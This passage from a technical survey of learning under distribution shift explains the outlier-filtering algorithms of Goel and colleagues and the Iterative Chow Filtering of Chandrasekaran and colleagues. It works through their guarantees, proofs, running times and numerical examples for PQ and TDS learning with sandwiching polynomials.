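*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends TDS learning from classifiers to networks with real-valued outputs. The error on a single input then has no upper limit, so a few extreme test points can dominate the average. The algorithms cover networks with any Lipschitz activation function, meaning one whose output changes at most in proportion to the change in its input. They require the probability of large inputs under P to fall faster than exponentially with input size.

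The algorithm runs in fully polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer and S-shaped (sigmoid) activations. This result requires P to be bounded. P must also be hypercontractive, which means that a polynomial's low moments limit how large its high moments can be. As before, the result assumes nothing about Q.

### Rejecting a test set that is almost unchanged

The moment test can reject test data from a Q that is almost identical to P. Goel and colleagues point out that this can happen when the total variation distance between them is only ε/d^O(k). In step 3 above, small differences between moments add up over all the monomials in a squared polynomial, so the proof requires each moment to differ by at most about ε/(B²d^(4k)), where B bounds the coefficients of the polynomials. For d = 100 and k = 2, d^(4k) is 10¹⁶. High-degree monomials are also sensitive to distant points. Moving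 an input ten times farther from the origin multiplies a monomial of degree 4 by 10,000.

A learner need not reject a test distribution Q that is close enough to the training distribution P. Any classifier's error on Q exceeds its error on P by at most TV(P, Q), so a learner with a training error of ε/2 could safely accept every Q within ε/2 of P. Comparing Chow parameters does not prevent these unnecessary rejections. In their later paper on Chow filtering, Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that the 2024 result does not extend to tolerant TDS learning, where the learner must accept every Q within a set distance of P. Goel and colleagues achieved tolerance by removing outlying test points and requiring only an upper limit on the averages of squared polynomials, not equal moments.

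## Removing outliers by finding polynomials that are too large on the test data

The proof for sandwiching polynomials uses the matched moments only to show that certain squared polynomials are about as small on the test data as under P, and it would also work if they were smaller. Goel and colleagues therefore require only that, for every polynomial p of degree at most k, the mean of p(x)² over the test data is at most a fixed multiple of its mean under P. If some p exceeds this limit, their algorithm rejects the test points where p(x)² is largest and checks again.

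### A shift of one part in a thousand

Let P be the standard normal distribution, and let Q be the same except that 0.1% of its mass is moved to the point 10. The total variation distance is 0.001, so no classifier's error can differ by more than 0.1 percentage points between P and Q. But the mean of x⁴ is 3 under P and 0.999·3 + 0.001·10,000 ≈ 13 under Q. A test that compares fourth moments would therefore reject all the test data because of 0.1% of it.

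Rejecting every input beyond 4 in absolute value removes about 0.006% of P and 0.106% of Q. About 94% of the rejected test inputs are at 10. The remaining inputs contribute 2.98 to the mean of x⁴, slightly less than the original 3, which is fine if the requirement is only an upper limit.

Suppose the extra 0.1% sits at 3.5 instead. P has about 0.047% of its weight at that distance or farther, so the test data outweigh P there only by a factor of three, and a cut would remove about one honest input for every two planted ones. But the mean of x⁴ is now only 3.15, so no cut is necessary. The general proof uses the same observation, that planted inputs can raise the mean of a square a lot only if they greatly outnumber the inputs that P puts in the same region. Rejecting the whole region then removes few honest inputs for each planted one.

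### Outliers that look ordinary one at a time

In one dimension the point 10 stands out by itself, but in high dimensions each outlier may look ordinary. A standard Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions produces points at a distance of about 100 from the origin. Suppose an adversary replaces 1% of a sample with points at distance 100 that all lie in roughly the same direction. *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* uses this construction to show why deleting the most distant points is not enough. The planted points are no farther out than the rest of the sample, yet they shift its average by 1. In d dimensions, a fraction ε of such points shifts the average by about ε√d.

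Checking each point in every direction doesn't separate planted points from honest ones, because an honest point is also at distance 100 along its own direction. But the planted points share a direction, while the honest points all have different ones. Along the shared direction, the sample's mean square is 0.99·1 + 0.01·10,000 ≈ 101, compared with 1 for a Gaussian. Once the algorithm finds this direction, it can easily find the planted points.

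*Optimal outlier removal in high-dimensional spaces* (Dunagan and Vempala, 2004) defines a point as an outlier if, along some direction, its squared distance from the mean is more than β times the average for the data. This definition needs no reference distribution, but a large group of outliers raises the average that its own members are compared with. In the example, a planted point reaches only about 100 times the average along the shared direction, while an honest point reaches about 10,000 times the average along its own.

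Later methods compare the data with what the uncorrupted distribution should look like. In 2016, two groups (Diakonikolas and five co-authors; Lai, Rao and Vempala) found the first efficient ways to estimate the mean of high-dimensional data when an adversary controls a constant fraction of it. The first group's method finds a direction in which the variance is too large and removes points that lie far out in that direction.

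In *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017) extended this from directions to polynomials. They wanted to estimate the Chow parameters of the true rule f from contaminated training data. Suppose a planted fraction ε of the examples adds s to the average of f(x)p(x), for some polynomial p. Since |f(x)| is at most 1, |p(x)| must average at least s/ε on the planted examples. Then p(x)² averages at least (s/ε)² on them, which adds at least s²/ε to the mean of p² over the whole sample. With ε = 1% and s = 1 this is 100, as in the example with the shared direction. So planted examples that distort a Chow parameter a lot also make the mean square of some polynomial conspicuously large.

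### The algorithm

Goel and colleagues use the same idea on test data. Their algorithm takes N unlabelled inputs from P, N inputs from Q, a degree k, an accuracy parameter ε and a number α between 0 and 1 that controls how lopsided a region must be before the algorithm rejects it. It works as follows:

1. Use the inputs from P to estimate the monomial correlation matrix M. Its entries are the averages, under P, of the product of each pair of monomials of degree at most k.
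2. Reject every test input x for which some polynomial with mean square 1 under P has p(x)² > B, where B = 4d³ᵏ/ε.
3. Among all polynomials of degree at most k with mean square 1 under P, find the p with the largest mean square on the test data. Rejected inputs count as 0 in this mean.
4. If the largest mean square is at most about 50/α, stop.
5. Otherwise find the smallest threshold τ for which the accepted test inputs with p(x)² > τ have at least 10/α times the share in the test sample that inputs with p(x)² > τ have in the sample from P. Reject all inputs with p(x)² > τ and return to step 3.

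The comparison in step 5 also adds a small allowance for sampling error to the share from P. Without this allowance, a single test input beyond the most extreme input from P would justify a cut.

The selector stores the matrix, the polynomials and the thresholds. It rejects a new input x if x fails the check in step 2 or if p(x)² exceeds the threshold for any stored polynomial p.

The largest p(x)² in step 2 is the leverage of x. For polynomials of degree 1 under a standard Gaussian, the leverage is 1 + ‖x‖². In general, the average leverage under P equals t, the number of monomials. With d = 100 and k = 2 there are 5,151 monomials, and at ε = 1% the cutoff B is 4 × 10¹⁴. By Markov's inequality, at most about one in 78 billion inputs from P has leverage above B. The step therefore removes almost nothing from P, but the later analysis needs it because a single very distant test input could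 otherwise dominate the mean of p², and sample averages would not give reliable information about Q.

### Why the search is an eigenvalue problem

Step 3 looks like a search through infinitely many polynomials. If c is the vector of p's coefficients, the mean of p² under P is cᵀMc. Let M′ be the matrix of the same averages over the accepted test inputs, divided by N. The mean of p² on the test data is then cᵀM′c. The algorithm has to maximise cᵀM′c subject to cᵀMc = 1, and the substitution c = M^(−1/2)u turns this into maximising

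uᵀ M^(−1/2) M′ M^(−1/2) u over all vectors u of length 1.

The answer is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix in the middle, and its eigenvector gives the coefficients of p. (If M is singular, a pseudo-inverse does the same job.)

For the mixture with 0.1% at the point 10, we can do this by hand for k = 2. The polynomials 1, x and (x² − 1)/√2 each have mean square 1 under the standard normal, and the product of any two of them has mean 0. In these coordinates M is the identity. The point 10 corresponds to the vector v = (1, 10, 70.0), whose squared length is about 5,001. So M′ is 0.999 times the identity plus 0.001·vvᵀ, and its largest eigenvalue is 0.999 + 5.001 = 6.0. The eigenvector points along v and gives

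p(x) = 0.700x² + 0.141x − 0.686.

This polynomial has mean square 1 under P and 6 under Q, and its value at 10 is about 70.7.

The algorithm as published would stop here, because 6 is far below 50/α. Even at α = 1, 0.1% of the data would trigger a cut only if it were at about 17.7 or beyond. Smaller constants can illustrate a cut. Suppose the algorithm stops once the mean square is at most 3, and can reject a region if its share of the test data is at least 15 times its probability under P. Since 6 is more than 3, the algorithm looks for a threshold, and the smallest one that qualifies rejects inputs above about 3.9 and below about −4.1. The cut is slightly asymmetric because p has a small linear term. It rejects about 0.007% of P, nearly the same as a cut at 4 in absolute value. The largest mean square on the remaining test data is about 1, so the algorithm stops after one cut.

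The eigenvalue computation takes time polynomial in t because it searches over squares of polynomials rather than over classifiers, whereas Rejectron's ERM calls are NP-hard for halfspaces. But t grows like dᵏ, so at d = 100 and k = 4, the matrix M has about 2 × 10¹³ entries.

### The two guarantees

With probability at least 1 − δ, the selector s satisfies two conditions:

- **Bounded squares:** E_Q[p(x)²·s(x)] ≤ (200/α)·E_P[p(x)²] for every polynomial p of degree at most k.
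- **Few rejections:** P(s = 0) ≤ α·TV(P, Q) + ε/2.

The running time is polynomial in (kd)ᵏ/ε and log(1/δ). Q may be any distribution. P must satisfy a condition that Goel and colleagues call tameness, meaning that a polynomial with mean square 1 takes very large values only with very small probability. Gaussians, isotropic log-concave distributions and uniform bits are tame for every degree. The algorithm needs samples from P but no formula for it.

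A smaller α lowers the limit on how much of P the algorithm rejects, but raises the limit on how large the squares of polynomials can be on the accepted test data. Total variation distance is at most 1, so the algorithm rejects at most α + ε/2 of P even if P and Q do not overlap. With α = ε = 2%, that is 3% of P, but squares on the accepted test data may be up to 10,000 times as large as under P. With α close to 1, that factor drops to about 200, but the bound on rejections is useful only when Q is fairly close to P. A learner that may reject individual points needs a small α, while one that accepts or rejects the whole test set can use a large one.

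Neither guarantee ensures that the accepted test data resemble P. If P is standard normal and Q puts all its mass at 0, the total variation distance between them is 1. But no polynomial of degree 2 with mean square 1 under P has a mean square above 1.5 under Q, and the algorithm accepts all the test data.

### Why it rejects so little of P

Suppose first that sampling errors are negligible, and leave aside the tiny amount that the leverage check removes. Each cut rejects a region whose newly rejected test inputs weigh at least 10/α times as much as the whole region does under P. No test input counts twice, so adding up the cuts gives

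P(s = 0) ≤ (α/10)·Q(s = 0).

Since Q(s = 0) is at most P(s = 0) + TV(P, Q) and α is at most 1, P(s = 0) is at most α·TV(P, Q)/9. The theorem's bound is nine times this, plus ε/2 to account for sampling errors.

Similarly, the algorithm rejects at most (1 + α)·TV(P, Q) + ε/2 of Q. This bound is very loose for some shifts. Let P be a standard Gaussian and let Q be the same Gaussian restricted to inputs whose first coordinate is positive. The total variation distance is 1/2, so the bound is more than half of Q. But the density of Q is never more than twice that of P, so no region can have 10/α times as much probability under Q as under P. Goel and colleagues prove a stronger version of the second guarantee for such cases. If the density of Q is at most 1/σ times that of P everywhere, for some σ above α/2, the algorithm rejects at most ε/2 of P, and therefore at most ε/(2σ) of Q. In the example,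 σ is 1/2, so the algorithm rejects at most ε of Q.

Another version covers an adversary who sees N inputs drawn from P and replaces as many as they like. With enough data, the number of unreplaced inputs that the algorithm rejects is at most α times the number of replaced inputs, plus εN/2. For example, if α is 10%, ε is 1% and the adversary replaces 20% of the inputs, the algorithm wrongly rejects at most 2.5% of the test set.

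### Why a threshold always exists

Step 5 assumes that some threshold τ satisfies the condition, which can be proved by contradiction. Suppose that, for every τ ≥ 0, the share of accepted test inputs with p(x)² > τ were less than 10/α times the corresponding share under P. The mean of a nonnegative quantity equals the integral over τ ≥ 0 of the probability that it exceeds τ, so integrating both sides would give a mean of p² on the test data below 10/α, since its mean under P is 1. This contradicts the fact that the algorithm reaches step 5 only if the mean on the test data exceeds 50/α. The gap between 10 and 50 leaves room for errors in estimating P from a sample.

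The argument also shows that each cut at least halves the mean square of the polynomial p that triggered it. The cut removes all values above the smallest threshold that qualifies, and the condition fails for every τ below that threshold. The same integral therefore bounds the mean of p² after the cut by about 10/α, or about 22/α with the proof's allowances for sampling error.

When the loop ends, no polynomial has a mean square above about 50/α on the test sample. The first guarantee follows if the sample is large enough that its averages match those under Q. The proof gives a bound of roughly 101/α, which the theorem states as the looser 200/α.

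### Bounding the number of cuts

Each cut rejects at least one more test input, so there are at most N cuts and the algorithm finishes in polynomial time. This bound does not guarantee that the selector works on fresh inputs from Q. Each cut adds a condition to the selector, and if the number of conditions can grow with the number of test inputs, the selector might overfit the sample.

Goel and colleagues therefore bound the number of cuts independently of N. They keep track of the trace of M^(−1/2)M′M^(−1/2), which is the sum of its eigenvalues. The trace is also the average leverage of the test inputs, with rejected inputs counted as 0. A slightly simplified form of the proof runs as follows:

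1. After the leverage check, no accepted input has leverage above B, so the trace starts at B or less.
2. The matrix has t eigenvalues, so the largest is at least 1/t of the trace.
3. A cut removes at least half of the largest eigenvalue's contribution and increases nothing else. The trace therefore shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − 1/(2t).
4. Whenever the algorithm makes a cut, the largest eigenvalue exceeds 50/α, and so does the trace.

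Reducing the trace from B to 50/α takes at most about 2t·ln(αB/50) cuts, or about 300,000 for d = 100, k = 2, ε = 1% and α near 1. In the paper's notation, this bound is of order k·dᵏ·log(Bd). It does not grow with N, so a large enough N makes both guarantees carry over from the samples to P and Q. The required N is polynomial in (kd)ᵏ/ε, but the proof does not specify the exponent, so it gives no usable sample size.

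### What changed from the earlier filter

The algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues has nearly the same outline. It discards points of extreme leverage, finds the worst polynomial with an eigenvalue computation and removes the points where that polynomial is too large. However, it assumes that the adversary has corrupted only a small fraction ε of the data. Their proof shows that at least two thirds of the points in each cut are corrupted, so the filter removes at most half as many clean points as corrupted ones. That is good enough when corruption is rare, but if half of the data were corrupted, the filter could remove clean points amounting to a quarter of the data.

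With the factor of 10/α, at most α/10 of the points removed in each cut are clean, so the clean points removed in total make up less than α/10 of the data, however many outliers there are. The method therefore suits an arbitrary Q, which may consist entirely of outliers. However, the algorithm cannot remove a region where the test data have less than 10/α times the mass of P, so the squared polynomials may remain correspondingly large on the accepted data.

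The second change concerns the degree. To prove that their loop ends, Diakonikolas and colleagues require every cut to remove some minimum fraction of the points. Goel and colleagues attribute the dependence on the degree to this requirement, which their own argument about the trace avoids. The two algorithms also choose their thresholds differently. The earlier one compares the data with a tail bound that holds for every polynomial of degree k and weakens as k grows. The newer one compares the data with the share of P that lies above the threshold for the particular polynomial. Integrating that share over all thresholds gives the polynomial's mean square under P, which is 1 for every degree.

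The earlier filter gives a much tighter bound when the degree k is low and there is little corruption. Under a Gaussian, it continues until no mean square exceeds 1 by more than about ε·(ln(1/ε))ᵏ, leaving out factors that depend only on k. At ε = 1%, this excess is about 0.05 for k = 1 and 0.2 for k = 2, whereas the newer bound is never below 200. But the excess grows to 4.5 for k = 4 and about 43,000 for k = 10, so the newer filter gives the tighter bound at high degrees. L2 sandwiching polynomials for halfspaces need a degree of order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.1 the degree is therefore around 100, and the excess is more than 10³⁵. The newer bound is still 200/α at that degree, and only the running time and the amount of data grow.

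## Per-point rejection when the training distribution is Gaussian or uniform

Goel and colleagues used their filter to build the first PQ learners whose running time is not exponential in some power of the dimension d. They assume P is a standard Gaussian or uniform over d-bit strings, and assume nothing about Q. Their learner for halfspaces relies mostly on geometry and needs the filter in only one case. A more general learner combines the filter with sandwiching polynomials and also covers decision trees, formulas and intersections of halfspaces.

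### Halfspaces under a Gaussian

For realizable halfspaces through the origin, the 2023 TDS learner of Klivans and colleagues needs little change to become a PQ learner. It already identifies the ambiguous inputs, meaning those given different labels by halfspaces whose normal vectors are close to its estimate of the normal vector v. A PQ learner can reject those inputs and make no errors on the rest, whatever Q is.

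This learner can fix its selector before receiving any test data. With d = 100 and a rejection rate of 1%, it must estimate v to within about 0.00125, which requires on the order of 250,000 training examples. The running time is polynomial in d and 1/ε. Selectors fixed in advance failed for intervals because a tiny interval can lie in a gap between training points. A halfspace through the origin always labels half of P as 1, so the learner can locate it from the training data.

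A general halfspace can go unnoticed in the same way as a tiny interval if its boundary is so far from the origin that nearly all training examples have the same label. Like the TDS learner for general halfspaces, the algorithm of Goel and colleagues treats this case separately:

1. Measure how often each label occurs in the training data.
2. If both labels occur more often than some fixed power of ε, estimate the direction and distance of the boundary. Reject every input on which the halfspaces close to this estimate disagree.
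3. Otherwise, predict the more common label everywhere. Run the filter on the test data with α = ε/2 and a degree k of order log(1/ε), and reject what it rejects.

The number of examples needed for the estimate in step 2 grows like e^O(b²), where b is the distance from the origin to the boundary. When both labels are frequent enough for step 2, b is at most of order √log(1/ε), so this number is polynomial in 1/ε. The learner uses the test data only in step 3.

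To see why step 3 works, suppose the common label is 0 and the true rule predicts 1 where v·x ≥ b. The learner's errors are the accepted test inputs with v·x ≥ b. Because (v·x)ᵏ is a polynomial of degree k, the filter guarantees that its mean square on the accepted test data is at most 200/α = 400/ε times its mean square under P. For a Gaussian, the latter is 1·3·5···(2k − 1). By Markov's inequality,

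Q(v·x ≥ b and s(x) = 1) ≤ (400/ε) · 1·3·5···(2k − 1) / b²ᵏ.

The filter's guarantee holds for all polynomials of degree k at once, so the bound holds whatever the direction v is.

For b = 6 and ε = 1%, the factor 400/ε is 40,000. The bound is over 1,000 for k = 1, which is useless, but it falls to 63% for k = 5 and to 0.7% for k = 10. Raising the degree from k to k + 1 at least halves the bound when b² ≥ 4k + 2, so a degree of order log(1/ε) is enough to outweigh the factor 400/ε if the boundary is far enough away. For ε = 1%, b must be at least about 5.6 for any degree to bring the bound below 1%. If the boundary is closer, the rarer label has a probability of more than about one in a hundred million, and the learner needs enough training examples to use step 2.

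The algorithm runs in time d^O(log(1/ε)). Every PQ learner can be turned into a TDS learner, so the statistical-query lower bound that Klivans and colleagues proved for TDS learning in 2024 also applies to PQ learning. Statistical-query algorithms therefore cannot run much faster in the range of dimensions the bound covers. The guarantees also hold if an adversary replaces any number of test points drawn from P, instead of choosing a distribution Q.

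### Filtering the test data and fitting a polynomial

The general learner works for any class with low-degree L2 sandwiching polynomials under P:

1. Run the filter on the test data, with α and its accuracy parameter both set to η/2. The result is the selector s.
2. Fit a polynomial p̂ of degree k to the training labels by least squares, with a limit on the size of its coefficients.
3. On accepted inputs, predict 1 where p̂(x) ≥ 1/2 and 0 elsewhere.

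The first two steps are independent. The filter does not use labels, and the fit does not use test data.

With these settings the filter rejects at most 3η/4 of P, which is within the allowed rejection rate η.

For the error bound, let f be the classifier in C that achieves the joint error λ, with sandwiching polynomials p_down and p_up whose average squared gap under P is at most γ. Write ‖g‖_P, as before, for the square root of the average of g² under P, and ‖g‖_A for the square root of the average of g(x)²·s(x) under Q, which counts only accepted test inputs. The proof follows the one for TDS learning, with the filter's guarantee in place of matched moments. Apart from sampling error, it runs as follows:

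1. The error is at most λ, for the inputs on which f itself is wrong, plus 4‖f − p̂‖²_A. As in the earlier proof, the sandwich gives ‖f − p̂‖_A ≤ ‖p_up − p_down‖_A + ‖p_down − p̂‖_A.
2. The filter guarantees that ‖q‖²_A ≤ (400/η)·‖q‖²_P for every polynomial q of degree at most k, so each term on the right is at most 20/√η times its value under P.
3. Under P, the first term is at most √γ. The second is at most 2‖p_down − y‖_P ≤ 2(√γ + √λ), where y is the training label, because p̂ fits the labels at least as well as p_down.
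4. Hence ‖f − p̂‖_A ≤ (20/√η)·(3√γ + 2√λ). Squaring this and inserting it in step 1 gives an error of at most λ + 12,800λ/η + 28,800γ/η.

Setting γ = εη/28,800 gives the theorem's error bound of O(λ/η) + ε. The proof needs an L2 sandwich because the filter controls only averages of squares.

The constants make the guarantee for noisy labels very weak. At η = 10%, the noise term alone is 128,000λ, so the bound is vacuous unless λ is below about 0.0008%. The later Chow filter of Chandrasekaran and colleagues removes this constant and needs only an L1 sandwich. This is separate from the question of whether any learner can improve on λ/η itself.

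### Running times

The table gives the degree required for a sandwich with average squared gap γ, according to the bounds Goel and colleagues used, and the resulting running time when η = ε. The first two rows are the special halfspace algorithms, which do not use sandwiching polynomials and need realizable labels.

| Class | P | Degree of the L2 sandwich | Running time for PQ learning |
|---|---|---|---|
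| Halfspaces through the origin | Gaussian | – | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| General halfspaces, realizable | Gaussian | – | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
| General halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform bits | Õ(1/γ²) | d^Õ(1/ε⁴) |
| Intersections of r halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform bits | Õ(r⁶/γ²) | d^Õ(r⁶/ε⁴) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform bits | O(log(s/γ)) | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Formulas of size s and depth t | Uniform bits | O(√s·(log(s/γ))^(5t/2)) | d^O(√s·(log(s/ε))^(5t/2)) |

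For halfspaces with noisy labels, the exponent is about 1/ε² in TDS learning, compared with 1/ε⁴ for per-point rejection, which needs γ proportional to εη rather than ε. For decision trees and formulas, γ appears only inside a logarithm, so rejecting single points increases the exponent by at most a constant factor.

As in TDS learning, most of these running times are polynomial in d only for a fixed ε, with large exponents. One example is learning decision trees with 100 leaves on 100 input bits, with realizable labels and limits of 10% on both error and rejection rate. With λ = 0, a slightly tighter version of the proof bounds the error by 14,400γ/η, so γ can be at most about 7 × 10⁻⁷. Cutting the tree at depth 28 achieves this, but a polynomial of degree 28 in 100 bits has about 8 × 10²⁴ coefficients, far too many to compute. With 1,000 bits, it has about 2 × 10⁵⁴ coefficients, but there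 are about 10³⁰¹ possible inputs, so the advantage over exponential-time methods grows quickly with d.

Halfspaces with noisy labels are worse. At ε = 0.1, 1/ε⁴ is 10,000, and ignoring constants and logarithms, d^10,000 is smaller than 2ᵈ only when d exceeds about 170,000. Even the special algorithm for general halfspaces is impractical when almost all labels agree. In the example with b = 6, k = 10 and d = 100, the filter has to compute a matrix with a row and a column for each of about 4.7 × 10¹³ monomials.

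Better polynomials could lower the exponent for halfspaces with noisy labels, but a lower bound on their degree limits the improvement. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) notes that sandwiching every halfspace with an average gap of ε requires a degree of order 1/ε². An average squared gap of γ implies an average gap of at most √γ, so the general learner needs a degree of at least order 1/γ. Since γ is proportional to εη, this is at least of order 1/ε² when η = ε. The special algorithm avoids this bound because it never approximates a halfspace near its boundary. It uses polynomials only to show that few accepted test inputs lie far out in any direction.

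### Better sandwiching bounds for geometric classes

For classes built from several halfspaces, the exponent also depends heavily on the number of halfspaces. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2026) reduced this dependence. The result covers classifiers that depend only on the projection of the input onto some r-dimensional subspace, which may differ between classifiers. Any function of r halfspaces has this property. The boundary must also be smooth, meaning that an input from P lies within a distance ρ of it with probability at most σρ, for some number σ.

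The construction first replaces the classifier's jump at the boundary with an upper and a lower ramp. If f predicts 1 where x ≥ 3, the upper ramp rises from 0 at 3 − ρ to 1 at 3, and the lower one rises from 0 at 3 to 1 at 3 + ρ. The ramps differ only within ρ of the boundary, so the smoothness condition limits their average gap. Since each ramp has a bounded slope, a polynomial of moderate degree can approximate it closely inside a large ball. Adding a small constant to the upper ramp's polynomial keeps it above that ramp inside the ball.

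Outside the ball, this polynomial might fall below f and so fail as an upper bound. Klivans and colleagues therefore add a high power of 2‖x‖/R, scaled by a small constant, where R is the radius of the ball. This term is tiny for inputs within R/2 of the origin and outweighs the first polynomial beyond R. Gaussian inputs rarely lie that far out, so the term adds little to the average gap. The construction of the lower polynomial is symmetric.

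Earlier constructions started with one-dimensional polynomials for the individual halfspaces and combined them along a decision tree. An arbitrary function of r halfspaces can need a tree with 2ʳ leaves, which made the degree exponential in r. Under a Gaussian P, the new construction gives a degree of about σ²r³/γ³, with these results:

| Class | σ, up to a constant | New L2 degree | Earlier L2 degree |
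|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections of r halfspaces | √(log r) | Õ(r³/γ³) | Õ(r⁶/γ²) |
| Any function of r halfspaces | r | Õ(r⁵/γ³) | Exponential in r |
| Convex sets in r dimensions | r·log r | Õ(r⁵/γ³) | None |
| Sign of a degree-q polynomial in r dimensions | q³r | Õ(q⁶r⁵/γ³) | None |

The new bounds grow more slowly with r but faster as γ shrinks. Klivans and colleagues omit the dependence on η when they state the consequence for PQ learning. With γ proportional to εη and η = ε, the exponent for intersections becomes about r³/ε⁶ instead of r⁶/ε⁴. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is smaller only when r exceeds ε^(−2/3), which means five or more halfspaces at ε = 0.1. The bounds also help only when r is much smaller than d, because the degree grows with r and the running time becomes exponential again once the degree approaches d.

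### What P has to satisfy

The 2026 construction allows a somewhat wider choice of P. For functions of halfspaces, P may be any distribution that is hypercontractive, puts little weight on thin strips, and has tails that fall faster than exponentially in every direction. The degree increases as the tails get heavier, and the result does not cover log-concave distributions with exponential tails, such as the Laplace distribution.

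The filter needs only samples from P, but those samples do not guarantee that sandwiching polynomials with a small gap under P exist. If P does not satisfy the theorem's assumption, the learner may accept inputs and mislabel them without warning. For TDS learning of halfspaces through the origin, Klivans and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the learner could also test the training inputs and refuse if they do not fit the assumption.

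Goel and colleagues leave open whether the assumptions on P can be weakened. If they were dropped entirely, the hardness results for arbitrary P would apply. Klivans and colleagues avoided those results for halfspaces, but only by letting the learner ask for the labels of inputs it chooses.

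## Filtering that takes the learned classifier into account

The general PQ learner of Goel and colleagues needs L2 sandwiching polynomials because its filter controls only averages of squares. For several basic classes, researchers have found low-degree L1 sandwiching polynomials but no comparable L2 ones. In May 2026, Chandrasekaran and colleagues published a PQ learner that needs only L1 sandwiching polynomials. Its new filter, Iterative Chow Filtering, treats the test inputs that the learned classifier labels 1 separately from those it labels 0.

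### The gap for DNF formulas and circuits

When P is uniform over d-bit strings, the best known L2 degree for DNF formulas of size s grows like √s, up to logarithmic factors, while the best known L1 degree grows like (log s)². At s = 10¹², √s is a million and (log₂ s)² is about 1,600.

The L1 bounds come from research on pseudorandomness. A distribution over bit strings is k-wise independent if any k of its bits behave like independent fair coin flips. For example, a random choice among 000, 011, 101 and 110 is 2-wise independent, although the first two bits determine the third. A monomial of degree k involves at most k bits, so a polynomial of degree k has the same average under a k-wise independent distribution as under the uniform one. Therefore, if a classifier has an L1 sandwich of degree k with error γ, its averages under the two distributions differ by at most γ. Linear programming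 duality gives the converse, up to a factor of 2 in γ. Finding a low-degree sandwich is thus essentially the same problem as finding how much independence is enough to keep the classifier's average close to its average under the uniform distribution.

Linial and Nisan conjectured in 1990 that, for constant-depth circuits, k only has to be a power of the logarithm of the circuit's size. Bazzi proved this in 2007 for DNF formulas, with k of order (log s)², and Braverman proved the general case in *Polylogarithmic independence fools AC0 circuits* (2010). Bun (2022), in *Lecture Notes 11*, describes how Braverman built the sandwich from two older kinds of approximation. One uses random polynomials that equal the circuit on most inputs but can be far off elsewhere, and the other uses polynomials with a small average squared error.

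Ordinary PAC learning requires only a small average squared error. Linial, Mansour and Nisan used this in 1993 to learn constant-depth circuits from uniform inputs in quasipolynomial time (here, d to a power of log s). But before Iterative Chow Filtering, no known PQ learner for DNF formulas ran in subexponential time.

### Why a selector cannot match Chow parameters

L1 sandwiches were already enough for TDS learning. The 2024 test by Chandrasekaran and colleagues accepts the whole test set if the Chow parameters of the learned classifier f̂ are nearly the same on the test data as under P. Rejecting test points until the Chow parameters match does not always give a PQ learner, because sometimes no useful selector can make them match.

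Suppose P is uniform on [−1, 1], Q is uniform on [0, 1], and f̂ predicts 1 where x ≥ 0 and 0 elsewhere. The simplest Chow parameter is the average of f̂, which is 1/2 under P. A selector that rejects at most 1% of P rejects at most 2% of Q, because Q is twice as dense as P on [0, 1]. The average of f̂ over Q, with rejected inputs counted as 0, is therefore at least 0.98.

The mismatch is harmless, because moving from P to this Q can at most double a classifier's error. The new filter therefore allows averages to grow by up to a chosen factor R > 1. Let s be the selector and ℓ the degree of the sandwiching polynomials. Apart from small additive errors, the filter aims to ensure that every nonnegative polynomial p of degree at most ℓ satisfies

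E_Q[f̂·p·s] ≤ R·E_P[f̂·p] and E_Q[(1 − f̂)·p·s] ≤ R·E_P[(1 − f̂)·p].

In the example, both inequalities hold for R = 2 even if the selector accepts everything. The two sides of the first are equal, and the left side of the second is 0 because f̂ predicts 1 on all of Q.

### The transfer lemma

Let f be the classifier in C that achieves the joint error λ, and write λ_train and λ_test for its errors on P and Q, which add up to λ. Let p_down and p_up be L1 sandwiching polynomials for f whose average gap under P is at most ε/(4R). Since p_down ≤ f ≤ 1 and p_up ≥ f ≥ 0, both 1 − p_down and p_up are nonnegative. Suppose the first inequality holds for 1 − p_down and the second for p_up, each with an additive error of at most ε/4. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that in this case

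Q(f̂ ≠ y and s = 1) ≤ λ_test + R·(λ_train + P(f̂ ≠ y)) + ε,

where y is the true label. The proof runs as follows:

1. As in the proof for the 2024 test, replacing f by p_down where f̂ predicts 1 and by p_up where f̂ predicts 0 gives Q(f̂ ≠ f and s = 1) ≤ E_Q[f̂·(1 − p_down)·s] + E_Q[(1 − f̂)·p_up·s].
2. By assumption, this is at most R·(E_P[f̂·(1 − p_down)] + E_P[(1 − f̂)·p_up]) + ε/2.
3. The sum in brackets exceeds P(f̂ ≠ f) by at most the average of p_up − p_down, which is at most ε/(4R). Multiplying by R turns this excess into at most ε/4, so Q(f̂ ≠ f and s = 1) ≤ R·P(f̂ ≠ f) + ε.
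4. If f̂ and f disagree on a training input, one of them is wrong, so P(f̂ ≠ f) ≤ P(f̂ ≠ y) + λ_train. On Q, an accepted error of f̂ is either an input where f is also wrong, which has probability at most λ_test, or one where f̂ and f disagree.

This argument never squares the gap between the polynomials. For example, suppose again that P is standard normal, f predicts 1 where x ≥ 3, f̂ predicts 0 everywhere, and p_up = (x/3)⁸, which averages 1.6% under P. With R = 10, the argument bounds the disagreement on accepted test inputs by 16%, apart from the additive error. The proof based on squared polynomials gives no useful bound with this p_up. Since f̂ and f disagree on only 0.135% of P, better polynomials could lower the 16% bound towards 1.35%.

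### How the filter finds what to reject

The learner first fits a polynomial of degree ℓ to the training labels by L1 regression, which minimises the average absolute difference instead of the average squared difference. It then thresholds the polynomial at a suitable value to get a classifier f̂, whose training error is close to that of the best classifier in C. The filter takes f̂, unlabelled inputs from P and Q, the degree ℓ, the factor R and an accuracy ε. It works with two regions, the one where f̂ predicts 1 and the one where it predicts 0.

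In each region, a polynomial p of degree at most ℓ is a candidate if the average of |p| under P is at most about ε/R, counting inputs outside the region as 0. Its mean square under P must also stay below a fixed limit. The filter proceeds as follows:

1. Reject every test input where some candidate for its region has an extremely large absolute value.
2. Find the region and the candidate p with the largest average on the test data. Inputs that lie outside the region or that the filter has already rejected count as 0.
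3. If this average is at most ε, stop.
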